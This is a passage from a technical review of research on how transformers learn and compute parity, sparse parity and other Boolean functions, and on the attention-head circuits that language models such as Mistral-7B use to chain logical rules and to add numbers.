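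*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the same idea in much larger models by varying the length of the numbers. It derives a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if a model's effective procedure stays the same. The accuracy of a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model fit the formula, but Gemini Pro's errors were erratic. When the prompt made all three models add digit by digit and write out each step, Gemini Pro's accuracy fit the formula too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may normally switch between algorithms depending on the length of the numbers. If so, a circuit found at one length might not describe how the model adds at another.

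## Parity and other functions of bit strings

A model that miscounts the 1s in a bit string by one always gets the parity wrong, whereas a model that estimates a sum can still come close to the right answer. Researchers compare parity with simpler functions that also take n bits and return one bit, to find out why some exact rules are easy to learn and others are not. Most of this work uses transformers trained from scratch.

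These are the functions, with their outputs for the string 10110:

| Function | Outputs 1 when | Output for 10110 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every bit is 1 | 0 |
| OR | at least one bit is 1 | 1 |
| Majority | at least half the bits are 1 | 1 |
| Parity | the number of 1s is odd | 1 |
| Sparse parity on positions 2 and 5 | the number of 1s at those positions is odd | 0 |

In sparse parity, the relevant positions stay the same throughout training, but the network has to discover them from examples.

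### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if we flipped them one at a time. The average over all 2ⁿ inputs is the function's average sensitivity. For three bits, the values are:

| Inputs | AND | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
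| Average over all eight | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

The differences in average sensitivity grow with string length. For 101 bits, it is practically zero for AND, about 8 for majority and 101 for parity. For majority on n bits, it grows roughly as √n, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Sparse parity on k positions has an average sensitivity of k, however long the string is.

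### What a transformer can compute

A transformer may be able to compute a function even if training never finds the right weights. For a fixed length, parity needs very little. An attention head that weights all positions equally gives the last token the fraction of 1s, and multiplying this by n gives their number, t. The ReLU formula for the sum bit of a full adder then extends to n bits:

parity = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t−1) + 2·ReLU(t−2) − … ± 2·ReLU(t−n+1).

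This takes n neurons, so eight are enough for 8-bit parity.

Theorists usually set a stricter requirement, that one transformer of fixed size work for every input length. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga prove that no such one-layer transformer computes parity. In one layer, each head's output at the last token is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The MLP and the comparison of logits add a fixed number of steps, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. An earlier theorem bounds how often flipping one bit can change such a sign. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer therefore grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, while parity's is n. Majority stays within this bound, and a one-layer transformer can compute it.

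Two layers can be enough to compute parity, but the known two-layer constructions need unusual features, such as position encodings that depend on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid these features with a four-layer construction. Each position's encoding includes a label, which is +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. If a string contains s ones, a head that attends only to position s reads the string's parity from the label there. For example, 10110 contains three ones, so the head reads the label at position 3, which is −1, meaning odd.

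The hard part is directing the head to position s, because attention produces averages instead of counts. The four layers do this as follows:

1. The first layer distributes the bits among a fixed, even number of separate strings and adds a single 1 to each. Every string then has at least one 1 but not too many. The added 1s cancel out in the overall parity because their number is even.
2. For each string, a head in the second layer gives the 0s much less weight than the 1s. Its output depends on 1/s, where s is now the number of 1s in that string.
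3. The third layer uses this output as an exponent in another weighted average, which multiplies the information about 1/s by about n¹⁰.
4. In the fourth layer, the attention score of position i is roughly a negative constant times n¹⁰(1/i − 1/s)², plus a term that is the same for all positions. The score is highest at i = s, so the head reads the label there. The last MLP combines the parities of the separate strings.

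The construction uses the factor n¹⁰ because 1/s and 1/(s+1) can differ by as little as about 1/n². Squaring reduces this difference to about 1/n⁴, and multiplying by n¹⁰ raises it to order n⁶, which is large enough that softmax gives the neighbouring positions almost no weight. For 256 bits, n¹⁰ is about 10²⁴. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training is unlikely to produce numbers this large.

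### Why solutions for parity are fragile

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the difficulty to the shape of the loss around a solution. When attention is spread over a string of n bits, each bit gets a weight of about 1/n, so flipping one bit changes what other positions receive by only about 1/n. The network has to amplify this small change until it reverses the output.

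It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is tiny and the division greatly magnifies their differences. Writing B for the total amplification by layer normalization, Hahn and Rofin prove that

C · (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n,

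where H is the number of heads and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the right side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more amplification. For majority it doesn't grow at all.

Strong amplification of this kind is fragile. A small random change to the weights makes the entries of the vector less equal, which raises their standard deviation and reduces the amplification. The network then computes a much less sensitive function.

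To measure this, Hahn and Rofin add a small random change to all the weights and take the average squared change in the output, which is +1 or −1. They prove that for wide networks and long enough inputs, this average is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, however small the change to the weights. For parity the ratio is 1, which is also the error of a network that always outputs 0. Solutions for parity on long strings are therefore isolated points surrounded by networks that fail. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply this problem.

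Their experiments support this. They trained transformers with unmasked attention on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and the fragility of the parity networks rose steadily with length. Fragility was orders of magnitude lower for majority and two simpler functions, and it hardly rose with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, fragility increased sharply just as the loss fell to zero.

Those 39 runs also show that training can reach an isolated solution. Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem describes the loss around a solution but not the path training takes, and that it holds only in the limit of long inputs. The theorem works best as an explanation of poor length generalization. A network with slightly inexact weights can be right on every 25-bit string and still fail on much longer ones.

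### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Sparse parity is hard to learn despite its low average sensitivity, because the learner has to find the relevant positions. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The parity of any wrong set matches the correct output exactly half the time, even if two of its three positions are right, so a learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is getting closer.

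In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that many kinds of network learn sparse parity with ordinary training. Their main tests used strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four relevant positions, and a few used longer strings, such as 50 bits with three relevant positions. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, which could mean that training is a random search for the right positions.

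The evidence suggests that the network does not learn by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. It also grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant positions, whereas a blind search through the possible weights would take time exponential in n.

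The gradient shows which bits are relevant before accuracy does. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, all with a weight of 1, the correct answer is the parity of two of them, and the loss rewards agreement between the neuron's output and that answer. Averaged over all 32 bit strings, one gradient step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.0625 times that rate. The weights therefore start to separate before the neuron can compute the parity.

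This works because the size of the gradient on a weight depends on how strongly majority correlates with the parity of a particular set of bits. The set is the other k−1 relevant bits for a relevant position, and all k relevant bits plus the irrelevant one for an irrelevant position. Majority correlates more strongly with the parity of fewer bits, so relevant positions get larger gradients. The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so it is harder to detect with longer strings and more relevant positions. Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat.

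Sparse parity also produces grokking when the training set is small and fixed. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, describe this as a competition between two largely separate subnetworks. At first, a dense subnetwork controls the predictions and generalizes poorly. Then the weights of a few neurons grow rapidly while those of the others slowly decay, and the sparse subnetwork they form takes over the predictions.

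Later work on grokking supports hidden progress more clearly than it supports this competition. Chou and colleagues found that representations improve before accuracy does, which is consistent with Barak and colleagues' results. Lin and Wang found that the total size of the weights can stay nearly constant until a network generalizes. This is harder to interpret, because growth in a few neurons and slow decay in the rest could keep the total nearly constant, but so could other changes.

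### Trained transformers on 8 to 256 bits

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson tested these functions and other tasks under the same conditions in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), to compare the results with the predictions of seven theories. Their main model is a transformer with four layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 256. They trained it separately on strings of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bits, using between 256 and 65,536 examples. Each combination of length and number of examples had five random starts, and each run lasted 2,048 training steps. They counted a length as solved if at least one run got 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, which means 95% correct when there are two equally likely answers.

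A separate experiment used models trained on a mix of lengths from 8 to 32 bits and tested on up to 256 bits. It covered three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position.

| Task | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained on up to 32 bits, tested on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR | solved | solved |
| Majority | solved | solved |
| Parity | not solved even for 8 bits | not solved |
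| Sparse parity, two positions | solved, but rarely from 64 bits | solved with some position encodings |
| Binary addition | solved only for short numbers | not solved |

The model did not learn 8-bit parity, even though there are only 256 possible strings and memorizing the answers would have been enough. With 65,536 examples, each string appeared about 2,000 times during training, and the test used the same strings. Accuracy on the training examples was still only 49.7–59.1% in the five runs. Eight neurons can compute 8-bit parity in principle, so training failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

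Altabaa and colleagues think that Hahn and Rofin's account comes closest to explaining this failure. But a theorem about the limit of long inputs explains little about eight-bit strings, and Hahn and Rofin's own networks learned parity on 25-bit strings. Hahn and Rofin used unmasked attention and learned position encodings, and they discarded runs that didn't converge, whereas Altabaa and colleagues used causal attention and trained for a fixed 2,048 steps. Since accuracy on parities can stay at chance for a long time before it jumps, some of the runs by Altabaa and colleagues may have stopped too early. Their result is good evidence that parity is unusually hard to learn with a standard training setup, but it does not show that transformers cannot learn it.

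Average sensitivity doesn't fully explain why AND was easy, either. The researchers made half of the strings all 1s so that both answers would be equally common. Flipping any bit of such a string changes the answer, so the average sensitivity of AND over the strings the model saw is slightly more than n/2 and grows in proportion to length, as it does for parity. This doesn't contradict Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which assumes that all strings are equally likely. AND is easier because an attention head can put nearly all its weight on 0s, wherever they are, and so detect a single 0 among 255 1s. Singling out a few bits doesn't help with parity, because every bit matters.

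Training on sparse parity became unreliable as strings got longer, and from 64 bits upwards at most one of the 25 runs at each length succeeded. The number of possible pairs of positions rises from 28 for 8 bits to 2,016 for 64 and 32,640 for 256, which fits Barak and colleagues' account of a signal that gets fainter. Average sensitivity can't explain the failures, because it is 2 at every length. Some models trained on strings of up to 32 bits, with the relevant positions among the first 20, were still accurate at 256. Long strings therefore make the relevant positions hard to find, but a model that has already found them can still use them when the strings are longer.

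The model failed to learn parity even when the prompt named the two or three positions whose bits it had to combine, so finding positions is not the only obstacle. It could, though, retrieve a single symbol from a named position at every length. Replacing parity with AND or OR made the task learnable for strings of up to 16–64 bits.

For binary addition, the model read two n-bit numbers and wrote an answer of n+1 bits, all of which had to be right. It succeeded only on short numbers. On longer ones, accuracy improved with more examples and varied widely between runs, so Altabaa and colleagues again suspect a learning problem. Long carry chains are also much more common in binary than in decimal. With random numbers, a binary column passes on an incoming carry half the time, when its two bits differ, while a decimal column does so a tenth of the time.

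The researchers also tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is small, so they serve here only for comparison. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, the models solved AND for up to 128 bits but failed on parity and binary addition as the inputs grew. They solved majority only for short strings, although the small transformers learned it at every length. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 solved parity for 128 bits but not binary addition at that length. Depending on the format, between 3% and 25% of its addition answers ran out of space and counted as wrong, but excluding them would not have changed the result.

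### Writing down the intermediate steps

Reasoning helps with parity because a model can write down a running XOR. For 10110, the steps are:

| Step | Result so far | Next bit | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last result is the parity of the whole string. Each step depends on at most two values, so its sensitivity is at most 2, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these steps and found that its fragility stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. In sparse parity, the steps also simplify the search, because each new result combines the previous one with a single relevant bit, so the network can look for one position at a time.

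The steps help only if training gives useful feedback on them. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simplified one-layer transformer that learns sparse parity, AND and OR. Suppose the model wrongly writes 1 at step 3 of the example. The next bit is 1, so continuing correctly from the model's own result gives 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 at step 4, but the correct chain has 1 there. If training compares each step with the correct chain, the target for step 4 is misleading until the model gets step 3 right.

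Lyu and colleagues prove that in this case the model learns the chain one step at a time. It learns all the steps at once if training always supplies the correct previous results, or if reinforcement learning rewards each step that follows from what the model wrote before. A reward for the final answer alone gives almost no information about parity, for the same reason that accuracy gives almost none.

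### Training a model to do without the steps

A model that has learned to write out intermediate steps can sometimes learn to answer without them. A method from 2024 is to train a model on complete chains of steps, then remove the written results one by one until it answers directly. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning through Internalization*, using running sums modulo n, chains of 15 to 25 steps and mostly four-layer transformers. With n = 2 and bits as inputs, the running sum is the running XOR.

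Training on final answers alone failed, but training on complete chains succeeded. Gradually removing the steps often produced a model that gave the right answer immediately, and even one-layer models sometimes did this. Wide models did better than deep ones with the same number of parameters. This suggests that the models don't simply carry out one written step per layer, since a 25-layer model would then have had an advantage on 25 steps.

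Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the models on inputs whose totals were unusually large or small. Models that wrote out their steps still did well, but accuracy on these inputs fell as the researchers removed more steps. Earlier work in 2025 had also found that reasoning without written steps can overfit to particular patterns.

Prime values of n, such as 11 and 13, were harder than composite values of similar size, such as 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can use the Chinese Remainder Theorem to split a composite n into parts, for instance by tracking a sum modulo 14 through its remainders modulo 2 and 7. They prove that the MLP width this requires grows with the sum of the prime powers in n, which is 2 + 7 = 9 for n = 14. But this can't explain why 16 was easier than 13, because 16 is itself a prime power and the construction needs at least as much width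 for 16 as for 13.

They also prove that the method works for sparse parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 9. While the model still writes every step, it learns that the first result is the bit at position 2. When training removes that result, the model has to output the XOR of bits 2 and 5 directly. It already uses position 2, so it only needs to find position 5, and in the next phase only position 9. Learning all the positions from final answers alone is believed to be far slower. But they built the odd-or-even function into the model's MLP, so the proof covers how a network can find the positions but not how it learns to compute XOR.

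### Possible circuits for parity

Much less is known about how trained networks compute parity than about how they compute modular addition. Hahn and Rofin measured the amplification in their successful networks but did not trace how the bits are combined. The advantage of width in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments is only indirect evidence of how those networks compute parity. A trained network could count the 1s and convert the count to parity with a row of neurons, point to a position as in the four-layer construction, or XOR the bits in pairs and then combine the results.

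Activation patching could distinguish some of these methods. The strings 1100 and 1010 both contain two 1s, so a network that counts should represent the same total for both. A network that XORs neighbouring pairs gets 0 and 0 for 1100 but 1 and 1 for 1010. Copying one pair's result from the 1010 run into the 1100 run should change that network's answer from 0 to 1, while copying the total in a counting network should change nothing. Researchers could detect the pointing method by swapping the representations of odd and even in the position encodings that the last head reads. This should reverse the answer if the network points to a position, but not if it converts the count with neurons.

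## Chaining logical rules in a three-layer transformer and in larger models

AND and OR were easy for the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained, because the operator applied to every bit in the prompt. They are harder to use when the prompt contains several rules and facts and the model must first find the relevant ones. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A Implies B* (previously titled *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*), using a three-layer transformer trained from scratch and the pretrained models Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The latest version, from June 2025, adds the larger Gemma-2-27B, which serves here only for comparison.

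### A problem worked by hand

A typical problem for the three-layer transformer looks like this:

- Rules: D or E implies A. P implies T. K implies D. T implies S. V implies E.
- Facts: P is true. V is false. K is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of A?

The rules form two chains that share no variables. The operator chain leads from K and V through D and E to A, and the linear chain leads from P through T to S. The model has to write the shortest proof, starting with the facts it needs.

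A follows from D or E, D follows from K, and E follows from V. K is true, so D is true, and OR needs only one true input. The proof therefore goes from K to D to A and does not include V. If the rule were "D and E implies A", the proof would have to use V instead. A rule with a false premise leaves its conclusion undetermined, because the conclusion could still be true for another reason. V is false, and that alone is enough to show that A is undetermined.

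The letter that starts the proof depends on the facts and the operator:

| K | V | With OR | With AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | K or V | K or V, and the proof needs both |
| true | false | K | V |
| false | true | V | K |
| false | false | K or V, and the proof needs both | K or V |

If the question is about S, the proof starts with P. To write this letter, the model needs the query, the rules, the operator and the facts, with no written steps to rely on. Once it has written K, it can find the next step by looking for a rule that begins with K. Hong and colleagues therefore concentrate on the first letter.

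### The three-layer transformer

The small transformer has three attention heads in each layer and no MLPs. It was the smallest model tested that got every token of every test answer right. It trained on two million problems with 80 possible variable names, and 80% of the questions were about the operator chain.

The second layer's attention output at the query letter depends on which chain the question is about. Outputs for the same chain point in similar directions, while those for different chains have negative cosine similarity. The third layer's attention from the position where the answer begins changes accordingly. For questions about the linear chain, over 90% of it goes to the query letter. For questions about the operator chain, less than 5% goes there and most goes to the rules and facts.

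To test whether the second layer's output causes this change, Hong and colleagues averaged that output over 1,000 questions about the linear chain. When they subtracted the average from the layer's output on new questions about the linear chain, the model consistently gave the correct first letter for the operator chain. When they added the average to the layer's output on questions about the operator chain, over 95% of the third layer's attention moved to the query letter, but the model usually failed to output the start of the linear chain.

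Probes explain the failure. When the question is about the linear chain, a linear probe can read the chain's starting letter from the residual stream at the query with over 97% accuracy after two layers, so the third layer only has to copy it. When the question is about the operator chain, no probe at any layer or position from the query onwards identified the linear chain's starting letter with more than 32.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the three letters in the facts. The added signal therefore made the third layer read an answer that the model had not computed.

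The successful switch is more revealing because the third layer found the start of the other chain even though the query in those prompts was still the end of the linear chain. It can presumably do this because each problem has only one rule with an operator, so the layer needs to know only which of two chains the question is about. A third chain might defeat this method. The single operator in every problem is a bias in the data, and Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) report in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* that models without a written chain of thought tend to memorize or to exploit such biases.

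For the operator chain, the first two layers produce a partial answer. After the second layer, a probe can read the operator from the residual stream with over 98% accuracy. Another probe, trained at the same point to predict the first letter of the proof, always predicts a variable with the truth value the operator calls for (true for OR, false for AND), but the variable may be from the wrong chain. In the third layer, two heads attend to the rules, and their combined output reveals the operator chain's two starting letters with over 98% accuracy. The remaining head attends mainly to the facts. A probe on the output of the whole third layer predicts the right first letter every time.

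These results suggest a matching procedure. In the example, the true variables are K and P, and the operator chain starts with K and V, so K is the only match. With AND, the match is V, the only false variable and also one of the two starting letters. But this procedure can't cover every case. If K and V are both false and the operator is OR, neither starting variable is true, and the model still has to choose one. Hong and colleagues say their evidence does not fully establish the exact algorithm.

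They also patched the residual stream after the second layer, at the position where the answer begins, between prompts that differ only in the operator. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%. The operator changes the first letter in only two of the four rows of the table, so a complete switch would have lowered accuracy on these questions to about 50%. The third layer therefore uses the operator information at this position, but it probably also gets some of it directly from the rules.

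### Four families of heads in Mistral-7B

The problems for the pretrained models are simpler, with only one rule per chain, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The operator is always OR, with one true and one false input, and D is always true. If A is true and B is false, the answer to a question about C starts with A, and the answer to a question about E starts with D. Six worked examples before each problem show Mistral-7B the format. It answers 96% of the questions about the linear chain correctly and 70% of those about the OR chain.

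Hong and colleagues patched one attention head at a time between two prompts that differ only in the query letter. They scored each patch by how far it moved the model toward the other prompt's answer, where 1 means a complete switch. Only a few heads and the first MLP had a strong effect, and earlier work suggests that the first MLP mostly refines the token embeddings. When models do addition, by contrast, the MLPs perform most of the computation.

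The researchers then patched the heads' queries, keys and values separately. Patching a head's query changes where it attends, while patching its value changes what it copies. Together with the attention patterns, this pointed to four families of heads, which also appear in Gemma-2-9B:

| Family | What the heads do | Layers in Mistral-7B | Layers in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | attend from the query letter to the rule that ends in it | 9–14 | 19–23 |
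| Rule-moving | carry this information to the colon before the answer | 13–15 | 20–24 |
| Fact-processing | attend from the colon to the facts | 14–16 | 24–26 |
| Decision | attend from the colon to the letter that starts the proof | 17–19 | 28–30 |

In Mistral, the clearest rule-locating head puts 93% of the attention it gives to the problem on the letter that ends the queried rule. The main rule-moving head puts 54% on the query letter, about ten times as much as on any other token. Only this head's value matters in the patching, so it attends to the same place whatever the query is. When the model answers correctly, the main decision head puts over 60% of its attention on the correct letter where it appears in the rule and the facts.

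Two further experiments tested these roles. The first swapped the order of the two rules, which does not affect the answer. Copying the rule-locating heads' keys from the swapped prompt should make these heads attend to the wrong rule. Doing so raised the loss much more than copying the keys of the other heads in the circuit. The experiment also revealed another group of heads in layer 15 that help locate the rule, which the earlier patching had missed.

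The other experiment swapped the truth values of A and B, so that the answer changed from A to B. Patching keys at the facts had a strong effect for only one group in layer 16, which includes two fact-processing heads and scored about 0.34. Patching the decision heads' keys there had little effect, but patching the main decision head's query at the colon scored about 0.28. The decision heads apparently use information that earlier heads have brought to the colon, rather than reading the truth values themselves.

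### What the sufficiency test measures

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran the prompt with the changed query, holding every attention head outside the circuit at its value from the original prompt and letting the MLPs run normally. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the new answer to the old one, as a share of its preference in an ordinary run. A score of 1 means the circuit fully produces the new answer, and −1 means the model still prefers the old answer just as strongly.

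| Heads that respond to the new query | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Full circuit | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| Without rule-moving heads | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Without fact-processing heads | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Without decision heads | −0.89 | −1.11 |

The circuits are small, with 14 heads in Mistral and 13 in Gemma. Hong and colleagues say that removing any family of heads makes the effect almost trivial, but this overstates the effect of removing the fact-processing heads. Without them, Gemma still moves about 60% of the way from the old answer to the full circuit's result, and Mistral moves 38%.

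This is partly because the test compares the logits of A and D, which are both true, so finding the right rule is enough to choose between them. Choosing A over B requires the truth values, but the measure leaves out B's logit. The high scores therefore show that the circuit finds the right rule, but give little evidence about whether it applies OR.

The test also can't detect anything the model computes before it reaches the query. The rules and facts come first and are the same in both prompts. Mistral processes text from left to right, so its internal values for them are identical in both runs. If it marks A as true and B as false while processing the facts, swapping the query can't reveal that. The score of 0.98 covers only the computation that depends on the query.

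### How far the small model predicts the larger one

Both models do some of the same things at the same places:

| Step | Three-layer transformer | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the query | identifies its chain by the second layer | finds the rule that ends in it |
| Passing on the result | sends a signal that redirects the third layer, or copies a finished answer | moves information about the rule to the colon |
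| Selecting facts | shortlists variables by truth value, from both chains | processes the facts after locating the rule |
| Choosing the first letter | combines the shortlist with the operator chain's starting letters | attends to the correct letter in the rule and the facts |

As the small model's results suggested, attention does most of the computation in Mistral, and the query position holds an intermediate result that later heads read. The order of the steps differs, however. Hong and colleagues conclude that Mistral goes from the query to the rule, then to the facts and the decision, without merging any steps, whereas the small model starts selecting facts before it has identified the relevant ones. None of the four families of attention heads in Mistral carries a signal like the small model's routing signal, although one rule-moving head moves rule information only when the question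 is about the linear chain.

Depth may account for much of the difference. The small model has only three layers, but it would need four successive attention steps to locate the rule, move the information, process the facts and decide, if each step depends on the one before. The tasks also differ, since the small model's chains are longer and it has to handle AND. A fair comparison would require training a deeper transformer on the short problems that Mistral solves, which would show whether pretraining or depth produces the separate steps.

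### When the model writes out its reasoning

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (earlier titled *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*), looked for parts of the model that do different jobs in longer proofs, where the model writes down every step. They studied five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models reason forwards from the facts. For example, a step that uses the rule "If O, F then R" lists O and F, names the rule and adds R to the known facts.

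The models were least certain at tokens where they had to choose a premise, decide whether the list of premises was complete, or choose a rule. For each kind of decision, Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact, a rule or a selected premise in the prompt and patched attention heads at the token just before the decision. Patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the original preference for choices of premise or rule, and 60–85% of that preference for decisions about whether the list was complete. In Llama, a single head accounted for about 30% of the effect on choosing a rule.

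The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers. Most groups of these heads restored much less of the original preference, probably because other heads read the same information and can take over.

The study therefore confirms the broad division between earlier heads that read and later heads that decide, but not the four separate families, because many heads do several jobs. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama helps to select both premises and rules. The study also measured a head's total effect through another head without holding the rest of the model fixed, so it doesn't show whether one passes information directly to the other. None of the five models is from the Mistral or Gemma families, so this is not a direct replication.

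Nguyen and colleagues also found that the three decisions depend most on different layers, and that the order of these layers differs from the order of the written steps. They take this as a sign of an internal structure that the prompt does not impose. The layer order is weak evidence for a sequence of stages, because the model makes each decision at a different token and runs through all its layers for each one.

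Ablation gave clearer results. Zeroing about 3% of the heads, chosen from those most important for all three decisions, reduced the accuracy of individual steps from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama to almost nothing. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers did far less damage. The models could still write proofs in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Accuracy also collapsed on ProofWriter and ProntoQA, two established sets of reasoning problems in ordinary sentences. It fell less on a test of general knowledge, but enough to show that these heads are not used only for deduction. Part of the damage may come from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, rather than from losing the information they carry.

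### Finding a rule and applying an operator

The operator in the Mistral problems is always "or" and exactly one input is true, so a model could solve them without using the word "or", by finding the queried rule and choosing its true premise. A model that found the rule but chose a premise at random would still be right half the time, so Mistral's 70% accuracy on these questions is not much evidence that it reliably uses the truth values. The experiment that swapped the truth values of A and B is better evidence, but it patched only individual parts of the circuit.

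In one experiment on Gemma-2-27B, Hong and colleagues changed OR to AND while keeping one input true and the other false. This changed the correct first letter of the proof, so the model had to use the operator. Two heads in layer 23 attended to both the operator word and the queried rule, and they had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. This shows that the operator affects the choice, at least in the larger model. But the model is still choosing which fact to cite, and it could do that by looking for a true premise after "or" and a false one after "and".

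In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments, the model can write the proofs without most of the logic in another way. All the given facts are true, and a rule with two premises requires both, so the model can check this AND by listing known facts until they match the rule. Deciding when to stop listing comes closest to evaluating an operator, and the selected heads restored the least for that decision.

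In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) required four pretrained models to apply logical operators. They gave the models facts (the truth values of some variables) and a formula such as "not A or not B". The questions covered 11 kinds of logical rule, and the models had to answer true or false immediately, without writing down the intermediate result that some questions required. Replacing the models' internal values with an average did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the formula, and late layers for the query. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts, and when a question needed an intermediate result.

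Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model answered both correctly. Mistral-7B-Instruct did this for 35% of pairs, and guessing would produce about 25%, so its results may include many lucky answers. Qwen3-8B got 75% of pairs right, which makes its results more reliable. Even for Qwen3-8B, the experiments show which layers matter but not how they apply the operator. Each question also has only one chain of formulas to evaluate, so the model never has to choose between competing rules, unlike in *A Implies B*.

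The short chains are another limitation. With one rule per chain, Mistral finds a rule but never has to derive one conclusion from another before it starts writing. After writing the fact, it reuses many of the same rule-locating and decision heads to write the rule, so it might handle longer proofs by repeating the circuit at each written step. The three-layer transformer has to link two rules before it writes anything. Probes can recover the starting letters it finds, but they don't show how it traces A back to K and V.

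The fixed format could also hide failures. Nguyen and colleagues found that the most important heads for most decisions were largely the same in three prompt formats, but all three formats used the same sequence of steps. Single letters also have no meaning that could mislead a model. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025) studied syllogisms and found mechanisms that transferred across subject matter, but knowledge from pretraining could still interfere with them. A model might therefore find the right rule about A, B and C but fail when the same rule leads to a conclusion that contradicts what it learned in pretraining.

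## Comparing circuits for addition and Boolean expressions as the problem varies

A circuit found on one kind of prompt may not describe how the model handles other versions of the same task. Sun (2025) tested this for addition and Boolean expressions in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun expects a model with a general method to use the same components for inputs of any length. A model that learns a separate method for each length must fail beyond some length, because it can store only a limited number of methods.

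### Soft circuits

An ordinary circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. Sun instead gives every connection a score and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. The score of a connection e is

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)],

where L is a loss and the average covers prompts of one type. To remove a connection, Sun replaces the value it carries with its value on another prompt of the same type. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities for each answer token move away from those of the intact model. Sun estimates all the scores from gradients with a method called EAP-IG.

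To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the connections in each by score and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model has only four connections, with these invented scores (ranks in parentheses):

| Connection | 2 digits + 2 digits | 3 digits + 3 digits | 2 digits + 6 digits |
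|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (1) | 1.50 (1) | 0.30 (2) |
| B | 0.40 (2) | 0.30 (2) | 0.05 (4) |
| C | 0.10 (3) | 0.05 (4) | 0.80 (1) |
| D | 0.02 (4) | 0.20 (3) | 0.10 (3) |

For n connections without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the difference between a connection's two ranks. Only C and D change places between the first two columns of scores, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Between 2+2 and 2+6 digits, Σd² = 10 and ρ = 0. With a threshold of 0.6, 2+2 and 3+3 count as equivalent, but 2+6 is not equivalent to either.

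If A and B had changed places instead of C and D, ρ would also have been 0.8, although A and B matter far more to the answer. Ignoring this difference is a weakness of ρ when the model is large. Sun draws a circuit for addition from the top 200 of about 79,000 connections. The other 99.7% largely determine ρ, and the order of connections that hardly affect the answer may be mostly noise.

Sun calls a model circuit-stable if, for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers, the average similarity between the circuits for two randomly drawn types of problem is above a chosen level. Common types count for more in this average. If we drew both numbers at random from those below 100 million, 81% of the sums would have two eight-digit numbers. Two randomly drawn problems would both be of this type 66% of the time, so the average would be high even if the model handled every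 other length differently.

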